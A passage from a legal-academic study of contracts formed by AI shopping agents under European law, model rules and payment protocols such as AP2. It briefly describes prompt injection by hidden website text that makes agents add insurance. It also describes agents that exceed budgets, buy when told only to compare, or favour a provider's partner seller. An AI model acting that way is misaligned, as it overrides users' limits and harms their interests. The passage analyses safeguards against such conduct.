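Subscriptions don't fit these old categories well. None of the provisions mentions them, and each payment looks like routine spending. The French guardianship list treats a nine-year lease as administration, so a long commitment is not necessarily a disposal. But an instruction to "handle my shopping" more naturally suggests purchases that end with delivery than payments that continue until somebody cancels them. Revue Banque, a French banking journal, says courts and banks should read vague mandates narrowly, whether general or special. That supports excluding subscriptions from the mandate unless the user mentions them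 or already pays for similar ones.

The codes also do little to limit the number of transactions. Their drafters worried about a steward selling the estate, but an AI agent can do as much damage through hundreds of small purchases, each of which counts as an act of administration. The French decree's emphasis on the effect on a person's property could help if a court considered the purchases together, but each seller would see only its own order. A total budget protects the user better than a list of forbidden transactions.

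### Which country's law governs the authority

The result may depend on which code applies. The EU's Rome I Regulation determines the law of most contracts but does not cover whether a representative can bind the principal. German courts therefore turn to article 8 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code (EGBGB), which gives priority to a valid choice of law and has separate rules for representatives who act in business or as employees. Otherwise, a lasting authority comes under the law of the country where the representative usually uses it, and a one-off authority under the law of the country where the representative uses it. If the seller could not recognise that place, the law of the principal's habitual residence applies. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Rahmen von Art. 8 EGBGB* (Liebig, 2020) considers whether an AI agent's usual place of use is where somebody programmed it, installed it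 or operates it, or where its server stands. An online shop can rarely see any of these places, so the law of the user's habitual residence will often apply in practice. A shop in Munich could then find that the authority a customer from Vienna gave an agent was too vague under § 1008 of the Austrian Civil Code (ABGB).

If a court instead treats the agent's order as the user's own declaration, article 8 is irrelevant and the Rome I Regulation applies. This could happen often in Germany, where the prevailing opinion treats AI as the user's tool, according to Kern's *From Code to Consent*. The law that would govern the contract then normally decides whether the contract exists. Under article 10(2) of the regulation, a party may rely on its own law to show that it was not bound, but only if it would be unreasonable to judge its conduct under the law of the contract. Kern overstates this exception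 by saying that a party may always rely on its own law.

### The unwanted insurance in France and the Netherlands

Suppose the agent buys a suitable laptop for €1,150 and adds insurance at €15 a month. It tells the shop and the insurer that it is an AI agent acting for the user, and a court applies the rules on representation by analogy.

Under article 1155 of the French Civil Code, the user's specific authority to buy a laptop covers that purchase and any accessory acts, such as paying for delivery. Insurance is a separate contract, and the user can buy and use the laptop without it, so the agent probably lacked the power to take it out. To hold the user to the policy under article 1156, the insurer would need a legitimate reason to believe the agent had that power. The agent's access to the user's shopping account is evidence that it may buy goods, but weak evidence that it may take out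 monthly insurance. The user could therefore keep the laptop and refuse the policy.

A Dutch insurer has a better argument, because article 3:62 covers acts that may be useful for the purpose of the authority. It could argue that insurance helps keep a work laptop in use. The user's best reply is the €1,200 price cap. After four monthly payments, the laptop and the insurance will have cost €1,210, so the policy exceeds the authority if the user meant the cap to cover everything. If the user meant it to cover only the price of the laptop, the insurer might win.

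The difference grows if the agent does not identify itself and the insurer sees only an order from the user's account. Article 1113 of the French code requires both parties to show a will to be bound, through a declaration or unequivocal conduct. Sending an agent to buy a laptop does not unequivocally show a will to buy insurance, although a French court might still protect the insurer's reliance on appearances. Under article 3:35 BW, users cannot argue that they had no will to be bound if the other party reasonably understood their declaration or conduct as an acceptance. The insurer must first show that the order counts as the user's declaration, but Dutch courts are willing to consider spheres of risk, which should help the insurer. A Dutch consumer who loses on this point can usually still cancel the policy within 14 days.

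## Model rules for contracts made by automated systems

Courts in France, the Netherlands and Germany have to fit AI agents into rules that legislators wrote for people. Several groups have recently drafted rules for automated contracts. Under these rules, a court attributes an agent's order to somebody without first asking whether anyone intended it. It then asks whether the order was too unexpected to bind that person. The texts have no legal force of their own, but states can enact them, courts can draw on them, and businesses can copy some of them into their contracts.

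### Attribution to the person who uses the system

The text with the widest reach is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with an official guide to each article (UNCITRAL, 2025). In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states give it favourable consideration. The Model Law is meant mainly for trade between businesses and leaves consumer protection to other laws.

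The Model Law applies to any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene. It covers both deterministic systems, such as the program that raises its bid by €1 after each refusal, and non-deterministic ones, such as the agent that looks for a laptop. Under Köhler's theory of computer declarations, only the bidding program's offers clearly count as the user's own.

Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed or intervened in its formation. For example, a court in a state that had enacted the article could not reject a refrigerator's order for milk just because the owner was asleep when it was placed. The court could still reject the order for another reason, such as a requirement that a person confirm it.

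Article 7 then settles whose order it is:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies between them.
2. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. A court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law determines what follows from the attribution.

The parties can agree on a procedure in a framework contract or by accepting a platform's rules. For example, a manufacturer and its supplier might agree that only orders sent through a particular system count as the manufacturer's.

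Without such an agreement, the second rule applies. According to the guide, this rule is meant to identify the person with the strongest link to the action. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and the court does not have to establish what the user was thinking. A company that only runs an agent as a service for its customers does not become the buyer of what they order through it. The Model Law does not rule out claims by users against that company.

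Four of the laptop users clearly used the agent to buy. The fifth wanted only a comparison and can argue that they did not use it "for that purpose". That reading is reasonable, but the guide's test is objective, and a user who has linked a shopping account to an agent is probably more closely connected to the order than anyone else. The argument is stronger if the agent found a card number that the user never meant to give it.

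The drafters also considered a rule on the user's state of mind. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. This is close to the "general will" that German scholars find in a computer's programming. The drafters left the question to judges. A German court applying article 7 could therefore attribute the €1,900 order to the user without finding any will to pay that price, but would still have to consider what the user wanted when applying the rules on mistake.

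More than 90 states have enacted an earlier UNCITRAL text, the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, and could add the new rules to their existing statutes. However, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, expect legislation to take time because lawmakers probably have more urgent priorities.

### When the other party may not rely on an unexpected action

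The Model Law starts from the principle that users bear the risk of what their systems produce. Article 8, which states may leave out, makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are met in the light of all the circumstances:

- The party to which the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

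The first condition is objective and depends on factors such as the type of transaction, trade customs and the information the user had about the system. During the drafting, some described an unexpected action as one that leads to a contract the party would not have made, or would have made only on fundamentally different terms, if it had known of the action from the outset. Article 8 covers an unexpected action whether it results from a programming error, a faulty transmission, interference by a third party or a system working as designed.

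A user who set a limit of €1,200 could probably show that an order at €1,900 was unexpected in this sense. That would be harder to show if the provider had warned that the agent sometimes exceeds its budget. The second condition is the main obstacle, because a seller who receives an ordinary order at the listed price has no reason to think the user did not expect it. If the agent had copied the limit into the order's comment field, the seller should have known that the order was unexpected, and so could not enforce the contract.

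The same distinction applies to manipulation. A seller who hides text on its website to make agents add insurance knows that the agents' users do not expect the insurance. But if a stranger hides the same text in a product review, an innocent seller can rely on the order.

Article 8 gives the user no defence against a seller who knew nothing, whereas German law allows avoidance for mistake even against such a seller. A state that enacted article 8 could keep its rules on mistake, because the article's second paragraph leaves them in place. Article 8 would then add little for German users in cases of mistake, but it could help where the agent chose badly without making a mistake that German law recognises.

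The closest German parallel is the rule on evident abuse of authority, which requires strong grounds for suspicion. The threshold in article 8 seems lower, because it is enough that a reasonable person in the seller's position would have known.

UNCITRAL made article 8 optional because many drafters thought existing law could deal with unexpected actions, and some feared that a separate rule would interfere with that law. The article also departs from the usual policy of applying the same law whether or not a machine is involved, since it would not apply if a human purchasing clerk placed the same surprising order. It does not settle who has to prove that an action was unexpected, which may matter a great deal when nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did.

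### Model rules for consumers

In April 2025 the European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on legal reform, adopted its Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts. The institute uses "digital assistant" to mean an AI-driven application that a consumer uses to make contracts. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), the 25 articles also cover the design of assistants, the contract under which a consumer obtains one, and the supplier's liability to third parties. The UNCITRAL text leaves all three subjects to other law.

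Article 22 is the central rule on attribution. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), it limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The rule is meant to protect consumers if the assistant malfunctions or goes beyond what it was supposed to do.

That purpose suggests that the consumer's expectations are decisive. If article 22 protected consumers only against sellers who had noticed the problem, it would be of little use in an ordinary online purchase, where the seller sees only the order. On this reading, the €1,900 order would probably not bind the laptop user even if the seller was innocent. The article would then have much the same effect as a limit on a representative's authority under German law.

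Consumers who delegate their shopping to an assistant have to expect some poor choices, such as a gaming laptop bought within budget for €1,150. They might be entitled to expect a better choice if the supplier had advertised the assistant as an expert in office equipment.

The model rules are also meant to prevent such disputes. Under article 6, the supplier must build in one of two controls or allow consumers to opt out entirely. With a confirmation model, the assistant waits for the consumer to approve the transaction. With an objection model, it can go ahead unless the consumer stops it.

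A confirmation step would prevent most of the unwanted laptop orders if the user read the screen. It would show the price of €1,900 and the monthly insurance, and a user who had asked for a comparison would be surprised by a request to approve a purchase. An objection model is more convenient but gives less protection, because a user who is asleep or in a meeting may miss the message. Both controls also affect attribution. A user who has approved a price of €1,900 can hardly argue later that it was unexpected, and a seller might say much the same about a user who ignored a clear notice.

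Other duties concern what the user can set and what the supplier must disclose. The European Law Institute's 2023 interim report, *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, already included principles on letting consumers set parameters and on disclosing those a supplier had set in advance. This matters in the laptop example because a user who types "at most €1,200" may not know that the assistant treats a budget as a preference rather than a strict limit. Article 12 of the 2025 model rules addresses conflicts of interest, such as a supplier earning a commission on insurance that its assistant recommends. Article 15 requires suppliers to warn users about trading partners that the suppliers know to be problematic.

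Sellers have duties too. Under article 23, a business may not design its website in a way likely to distort or impair an assistant's ability to perform its functions. The hidden text that adds insurance would be an obvious breach. Sellers also generally may not shut out assistants, though they may sometimes have good reason to, for instance to stop automated buyers from getting around a limit on concert tickets.

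### Letting the parties define the unexpected

Neither text defines exactly when an action is unexpected, so other drafters have worked on guidance and contract terms that could be used without waiting for legislation.

*Principles for AI in Contracting*, which Wendehorst first wrote in 2022 and revised in 2023 and 2024, proposes principles for applying existing law and developing new law. Its intended readers are legislators, courts and people who draft industry standards, terms of use or individual contracts. Like the UNCITRAL text, it mainly covers commercial contracts. It could influence a judge even in a country with no legislation on the subject, as other scholarship does.

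Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner have taken a more practical route by drafting terms for businesses to include in their contracts. The terms are a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL, and the version of May 2026 is a working draft that the institute has not approved. Its basic rule is that each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner draft then offers three definitions of an unexpected outcome:

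- an action outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably expect, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract
- an action that departs from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract

Suppose a company's agent regularly buys laptops from the same supplier, and someone at the company tells it to spend at most €1,200 on each. Under the first definition, an order at €1,900 is unexpected only if the contract contains the limit, in which case the supplier knows about it. Under the third, a limit that the company gave only to its agent may be enough. The words "in accordance with the contract" give the supplier some protection, but by accepting this definition it takes on a risk it may be unable to see. The second definition is the most flexible, and its results are the hardest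 to predict. The company could cite the price of its earlier orders, while the supplier could reply that companies sometimes need a better machine.

The draft also requires companies to set their agents' parameters to match those in the contract. A company that agreed to a limit of €1,200 but entered €12,000 would therefore breach its promise. This rule is sensible because only the company can check the setting.

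The parties can also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. One option frees the user automatically. Another only lets the user object, so that both sides can review the action and decide whether it should bind the user. Two more options require a user who does not want to be bound to give prompt notice. Under one of these, a user who misses the deadline remains bound, which is the clearest solution for a supplier waiting to ship forty laptops. The other expressly lets the user accept the unexpected contract. That is convenient if the agent has found a bargain, but the supplier has no such choice, so the option invites the cherry-picking that worries Müller.

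These terms bind only the parties that agree to them, so they do not help a consumer whose agent buys from an unfamiliar shop. The European Law Institute has a follow-up project that also covers consumer contracts and runs until March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

### Whose expectations limit attribution

The UNCITRAL rule and the consumer rules differ most in how they treat the seller's knowledge. Under article 8 of the Model Law, the user's reasonable expectations limit the seller's rights only if the seller knew or should have known that the order departed from them. Under article 22 of the consumer rules, the consumer's expectations appear to be enough on their own. Neither rule depends on what the seller expected. The UNCITRAL guide explains that the question is what the seller ought to have known about the user.

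The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to the four unwanted laptop orders. It assumes that the user is a consumer, that a court applies the Model Law anyway, and that nobody invokes the rules on mistake or the right of withdrawal. In the third column, the agent has passed the user's full instruction to the seller.

| Order | Model Law, seller sees only the order | Model Law with article 8, seller also sees the instruction | Consumer rules |
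|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming laptop for €1,150 | Binds the user | Probably binds the user | Probably binds the user |
| Suitable laptop for €1,900 | Binds the user | Does not bind the user | Probably does not bind the user |
| Insurance at €15 a month | Binds the user | Probably does not bind the user | Probably does not bind the user |
| Purchase instead of a comparison | Probably binds the user | Does not bind the user | Probably does not bind the user |

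The user would find it hard to get out of buying the gaming laptop under either set of rules. Even a seller who reads "for work" may assume that the user does demanding graphics work or likes the machine. If the instruction said "no gaming laptops", the order would be clearly unexpected, and a seller who saw the instruction would have no excuse for assuming that the user wanted one.

Article 7 of the Model Law comes closest to the risk principle because it makes users responsible for their systems whether or not they were careless. Its drafters agree with the German scholars who call software a tool, and they avoided the word "decision" so as not to suggest that a system has a will of its own. But they left the rules on mistake to national law, so they did not adopt Wiebe's position that users should have no right of avoidance.

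The consumer rules resemble representation more closely, even though they also treat the assistant as a tool. The seller's claim against the agent under § 179 BGB is worthless, but the supplier's liability to third parties may make up for this. If the supplier must compensate the seller, the law can release the consumer without leaving the seller to bear the whole loss.

### Objections to the consumer rules

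Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised this question of fairness when the institute presented its rules in June 2025. One of her main criticisms concerned traders who deal with an unpredictable assistant. The seller of the €1,900 laptop has done nothing wrong and may already have paid to ship it. If article 22 releases the consumer completely, the seller needs a claim against the supplier, and a small shop may struggle to pursue a large technology company over €40 in shipping costs.

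Tang also doubted that treating assistants as tools avoids the law of agency, because the rules give assistants features that resemble those of a legal agent. This describes the rules fairly, since people do not normally ask whether a tool has exceeded its authority, but it does not show that the result is wrong. The drafters of the BGB settled the consequences of common mistakes without deciding between the will theory and the declaration theory. A legislature could likewise decide who bears the loss when an assistant overreaches without deciding what an assistant is.

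Tang thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer, a senior official at the European Commission, praised the work for making AI contracting more certain but warned against obligations that are too rigid. According to the European Law Institute, the discussion that followed also covered insurance and suppliers as the parties best able to avoid the risk. Suppliers' ability to avoid the risk is the strongest argument for the rules, because a supplier can enforce a price cap as a strict limit for every user at once, whereas each user can only hope the assistant obeys it. The argument is weaker where the user gave a vague instruction or a dishonest website tricked the assistant, because the supplier then controls only part of what went wrong.

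The drafters have defended their approach as a whole. In *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, Twigg-Flesner (2025) calls the rules innovative and recommends them as a template for consumer law in the United Kingdom. He led the drafting, so his assessment is not independent. Marie Jull Sørensen, who also worked on the rules, was open to turning them into model contract terms. Suppliers could then test them before any legislature made them compulsory, although the suppliers most likely to volunteer probably have assistants that already work well.

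### From order buttons to the design of agents

EU consumer law currently focuses on the moment of purchase. Under article 8(2) of the Consumer Rights Directive, an online shop must make sure consumers explicitly acknowledge that their order obliges them to pay. Shops usually do this with a button labelled "buy now" or something similar. If a shop does not comply, the order does not bind the consumer.

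The rule protects people from discovering too late that a supposedly free service costs money. Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, notes that it is unclear whether an agent can give the required acknowledgement for the consumer or a human must confirm. If a human must confirm, a consumer might be able to reject any order that an agent placed alone, including the suitable laptop at €1,150. Shops would then have good reason to turn agents away.

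Some agents operate websites much as people do and can click on buttons, but others exchange data directly with the seller's system and never encounter a button. Busch argues that rules about the wording and position of buttons are impossible to follow for agents of the second kind. He suggests equivalents in the data exchange, such as a way for an agent to withdraw from a contract without the withdrawal button a human customer would use.

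Busch argues more broadly that the important human decision now comes earlier, when the consumer sets up the agent and tells it what it may do. He therefore thinks consumer law should focus more on that stage and on how suppliers design agents. Fairly light rules may be enough if a person still approves each purchase, but Busch would require stronger safeguards in advance if the agent buys on its own. These might include compulsory "circuit-breakers" that make the agent ask the consumer again above a certain price or for certain kinds of product.

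A circuit-breaker set at €1,500 would have stopped the €1,900 laptop. One that applied to every new subscription would have stopped the insurance. Neither would have stopped the gaming laptop, which wasn't expensive or an unusual kind of purchase. Better information might have helped there. Busch suggests in *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* that sellers should give agents more detailed product data than a human would want to read. An agent could then check a machine's weight, noise and battery life against the needs of somebody who works on trains.

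Moving protection to the design stage leaves a gap in contract law. If a supplier omits a compulsory circuit-breaker and the agent spends €1,900, the supplier has broken the rules but the seller has not, and it is still unclear whether the sale is valid. Busch acknowledges that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss when an agent exceeds a spending limit. He co-wrote the institute's model rules and recommends their combination of design duties and contractual rights as a source of inspiration.

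Busch wanted the EU to address these problems in its planned Digital Fairness Act. He thought the most urgent were the validity of contracts made through agents, sellers' manipulation of agents, and the acknowledgement of payment obligations. He accepted that early legislation might misjudge a technology that is still changing, but considered it riskier to wait until a few companies controlled the market, as he thought the EU had done with online platforms. He therefore proposed starting with guidance and a few targeted rules, and writing technical requirements once it was clearer which standards agents would use.

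The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital markets. A separate directive in the same package would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the order-button rule. Neither is law yet, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions.

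The proposal addresses manipulative website design and features that encourage compulsive use. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in it but leave open whether it can protect consumers well when they use AI agents. For now, a shop that sells to a consumer's agent has to work with a button rule that the EU wrote for human customers.

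## Turning a user's intent into limits that can be checked

Even without new legislation, users can best keep an agent's contracts close to what they intended by setting limits that a computer or a seller can check. Such a limit may stop an unwanted order before it reaches the seller. If the order goes out anyway, a seller who could see the limit will struggle to claim good faith.

The seller never reads a limit that appears only in the prompt, the text the user types to the agent, and the agent may overlook it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who hands an agent a credit card number and tells it to book a flight within a budget. That user depends on the agent behaving as expected and resisting manipulation. South and colleagues prefer that the agent buy through a booking service that stores the card securely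 and enforces a spending limit.

### Seven kinds of limit

The table sets out the main limits a user might choose for the laptop purchase.

| Limit | Example | Can software enforce it? | Can the seller see it? | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of transaction | "One laptop and nothing else" | Yes, if it has a list of permitted products | Yes, if the agent passes on the list | Whether a tablet with a keyboard is a laptop |
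| Price ceiling | "At most €1,200" | Yes | Only if somebody discloses it | Whether it includes delivery and later payments |
| Counterparties | "Only from these three shops" | Yes | Yes, if the agent passes on the list | Whether independent sellers on a shop's website count |
| Duration | "By Friday" | Yes | Yes, if the order shows an expiry date | Whether the contract itself may run for longer |
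| Number of contracts | "Once" | Yes, if something keeps count across all shops | Not the orders placed elsewhere | Whether the agent may replace a cancelled order |
| Purpose | "For work" | No, only substitutes such as weight or memory | Yes, if the agent mentions it | Whether the laptop suits this user's work |
| Confirmation | "Ask me before you order" | Yes, if the agent cannot pay without approval | Yes, if the seller receives proof of approval | Whether the user read what they approved |

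A price ceiling is the easiest limit to check because software only has to compare two numbers, but the user must still say what the ceiling covers. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A ceiling on the price of the eggs alone would not have limited the fees.

A price ceiling also doesn't make an agent get the best price. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the more expensive offer because its provider has a deal with that seller. Either purchase would pass a check against the $500 limit.

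Purpose is much harder to check. Riedl and Desai note that nobody can list every acceptable and unacceptable action in advance, whether the agent is a person or a program. American agency law fills the gaps with implied authority, which covers what an agent can reasonably understand the task to require. For example, an agent told to spend up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day may choose a courier at $95 over the post at $75 if the post has recently been unreliable.

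Users can make their intent easier to check by listing features instead of a purpose. Instead of asking for a laptop "for work", a user could ask for one with at least 16 GB of memory, a weight under 1.6 kg and no separate graphics card. Software can compare these requirements with a data sheet, and most gaming laptops would fail the last one. But a laptop that meets all three may still not run the user's accounting program.

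### How the Agent Payments Protocol records a mandate

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, is drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a similar system from Mastercard, to develop standards for agents.

AP2 turns a user's instructions into digitally signed records, which it also calls mandates. A digital signature shows which key approved a record and whether anybody has changed it since. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two types. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may spend. Either type can be "open", which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or "closed", which approves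 one particular basket.

If the user is present at the end, they see the finished basket and sign the closed mandates themselves. Legally, this is much like clicking on "buy". If the user wants the agent to buy in their absence, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a longer process:

1. The user gives the agent a task. The agent turns it into limits and repeats back what it thinks the user wants.
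2. A "trusted surface", such as a wallet app, displays the limits. AP2 does not allow a language model to run this screen.
3. The user approves the limits, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates. These name the agent's digital key, so another agent cannot use them.
4. The agent searches for a suitable product and fills a basket. The seller signs the basket, which fixes its contents and price.
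5. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket. It sends the payment records to a "credential provider", such as the user's digital wallet, which compares them with the user's limits and issues a payment token if they match.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout records to the seller, who compares the basket with the limits on what the agent may buy. The seller's payment processor then checks the payment.
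7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary software must run all these checks. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might still choose a bad laptop, but it should not be able to exceed the user's limits.

An open Checkout Mandate is more like the written power of attorney in § 172 BGB than a blank form, because it states what the agent may do and the agent shows it to the seller. It can also include an expiry date, so the user doesn't have to get it back. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and its sample mandates expire after an hour.

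According to the documentation, the seller's signature in step 4 signals that the seller will fulfil the order. A German court could therefore treat the signed basket as a binding offer, unlike an ordinary shop display. The contract would then form when the agent's acceptance reached the seller.

### Which limits AP2 can check

AP2's *Payment Mandate* can limit the price, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, the dates, the payment method and the recipients. If the agent chose the €1,900 laptop, the credential provider would refuse to issue a payment token. The seller would have prepared a basket by then but would not have received an order, so the user would have no contract to dispute.

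The price ceiling goes to the companies that handle the payment, so the seller may never see it. This protects the user's bargaining position, because a seller who knows that a customer will pay up to €1,200 has little reason to offer a laptop for €1,050. But if the agent bypasses AP2 and orders the €1,900 laptop through a stored customer account, the seller can truthfully say it did not know about the ceiling. This may differ if the shop processes its own payments, as AP2 allows, and its system had already received the ceiling. A court could then attribute that information to the shop, as the German judgments cited by Linke did with other automatically processed information.

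The seller does see the limits in the Checkout Mandate, which can restrict where the agent shops and what it buys. AP2's test for items is strict. In its example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with red shoes and socks passes. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one with red shoes alone. The laptop basket would also fail if it included insurance, because the user did not list it.

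AP2's limit on items uses product identifiers, often a shop's stock numbers, and "a laptop for work" has no stock number. The agent can search first and ask the user to approve a list of models. It can also leave out the limit on items, but then the seller has nothing to compare the basket with. Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2, but each needs an exact test that ordinary software can run. They could probably write a test for "at least 16 GB of memory", but probably not one for whether a laptop is suitable "for work".

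If a seller's software does not recognise a limit or cannot tell whether the basket meets it, the check fails and the seller can bring the user back to approve the basket. A vague limit may therefore lead to a request for approval instead of a purchase, but only if the signed mandate includes that limit.

AP2 enforces limits on the number of contracts less firmly. An agent must not use the same open mandate for a second basket unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. That rule depends largely on the agent's own software, since payment companies may reject duplicates but do not have to. A total budget is safer because the payment side tracks the spending. Two laptops at €1,150 each cost €2,300, so a budget of €1,200 would block the second even if the agent had no record of the first.

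People can make mistakes even with numerical limits. The specification states the maximum price in cents, but one of its examples appears to use dollars. A developer who confused the two could turn a limit of €1,200 into €12 or €120,000. The user should notice the error on the approval screen if it shows the limit the system will actually apply.

These safeguards protect only purchases made through AP2. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the technical guide for a related shopping protocol, the mandates apply only if both the seller and the agent's platform support them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that sellers, card issuers and card networks do not yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents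 for comment.

### Delegation credentials and identity wallets

South and colleagues propose a broader system called authenticated delegation, which could cover an agent's access to any online service. The user issues a digital credential that identifies the agent, links it to the user and lists what it may do. The agent presents this credential to a service, which can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person allowed the action.

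The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that let people log in to one service through another or give an app access to their calendar. South and colleagues also want to translate permissions stated in ordinary language into precise access rules, which an auditor could inspect.

They use a medical example to show why the other side should be told about an agent's limits. A doctor lets an agent log in to a medical portal, which treats the agent as able to do whatever the doctor can and gives it a patient's whole file, including a video. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credential had stated the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

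A shop could use the same method to learn that an agent may compare laptops but not buy them. This would help a user who wanted only a comparison. The credential would also show that the customer is an agent, which matters under some theories, such as the Austrian rule on open blanks. But the shop's system would have to read and apply the restriction. If the shop ignored a clear "compare only" restriction and accepted an order, it would find the order very hard to enforce.

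The EU's digital identity wallets could provide another way to identify the person behind an agent. These apps hold electronic attestations, which are statements about the wallet's holder signed by a trusted body. An attestation might confirm the holder's age or their power to represent a company, but a shop could not tell from that alone that the holder's agent may spend €1,200 on a laptop this week.

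AP2 suggests how a wallet could also record that. The agent sends the wallet its proposed limits and requests a credential. The wallet displays both the limits and the request and, if the user approves, signs a response that ties the credential to the limits. It can withhold details the other side does not need, so a payment company might see only the last four digits of a card from the credential. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the European wallet project WE BUILD see the wallets as a foundation for trust in shopping agents. As the title indicates, this is a target for standards. Rida's idea that a wallet could show sellers an agent's spending limit is technically plausible, but a user cannot yet assume that an ordinary shop would understand it.

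### What a signed record proves

Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), an analysis by Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, begins with a case much like the unwanted laptop purchase. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

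The purchase can go through despite the user's instruction not to buy, because the user may have given the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. That permission still works at the checkout, but only the agent's provider has the instruction. Luitel wants the provider to turn each request into limits that the user approves before the agent starts, and to sign a record linking those limits to the user's account and the agent. Every company involved would keep the same reference number for the task. The shop would check the limits before completing the sale, and the records would show any later changes.

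AP2 provides some of this. After a purchase, the records can show which limits someone approved, which basket the seller offered and whether the basket met the limits. With these records, the seller of a suitable laptop at €1,150 could prove that the user had authorised the purchase, and a user who received the €1,900 laptop would have good evidence that the agent broke a limit.

The record is weaker evidence of what the user originally meant. The agent drafts the limits, and AP2 does not specify how it should work out what the user wants. Suppose the user types "a laptop for work, at most €1,200" and the agent turns this into "any laptop, at most €1,200". If the user approves the second version, the signature covers even a gaming laptop. Luitel would keep the original request as well, so investigators can compare the two. A court would probably start with the version the seller received,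 but the original words could help the user prove a mistake.

What a signature proves also depends on who signs. AP2 allows the agent's provider to sign after the user has approved the limits on the provider's screen. This is simpler than using a separate wallet, but the signature then directly proves only that the provider recorded an approval. If the user denies having approved anything, the provider is not a neutral witness, since it may be liable if its agent made an error.

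A technically valid mandate can also be legally defective. A fifteen-year-old might approve a purchase on a parent's phone, or an employee might give an agent a budget they have no power to spend. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show technical permission but not whether somebody validly granted legal authority or who is responsible. They propose registering agents, linking each one to a legally responsible person and attaching legal terms that software evaluates before the agent acts. That might be worthwhile for companies whose agents make large contracts with one another, but it seems excessive for buying a laptop.

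Luitel notes that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their records. A shop might delete its records after a few months, before the user discovers that the agent also took out a subscription.

### How well agents keep to instructions

External checks matter partly because agents don't always do what users tell them. Researchers have tested this mainly by giving agents shopping tasks with many requirements. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 145 tasks involving real products, with 558 scenarios in all, created with 35 experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 17.76% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 15.82%. The agents had trouble verifying several requirements together and handling conflicting product information.

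*Shopping Companion* (2026) tests whether an agent remembers preferences from a user's earlier conversations and applies them to a new purchase. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of cases without special training. Most of its failures came from checking products too little or using its tools incorrectly. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 63.5%. All the models did relatively poorly when they had to combine several compatible products within a budget.

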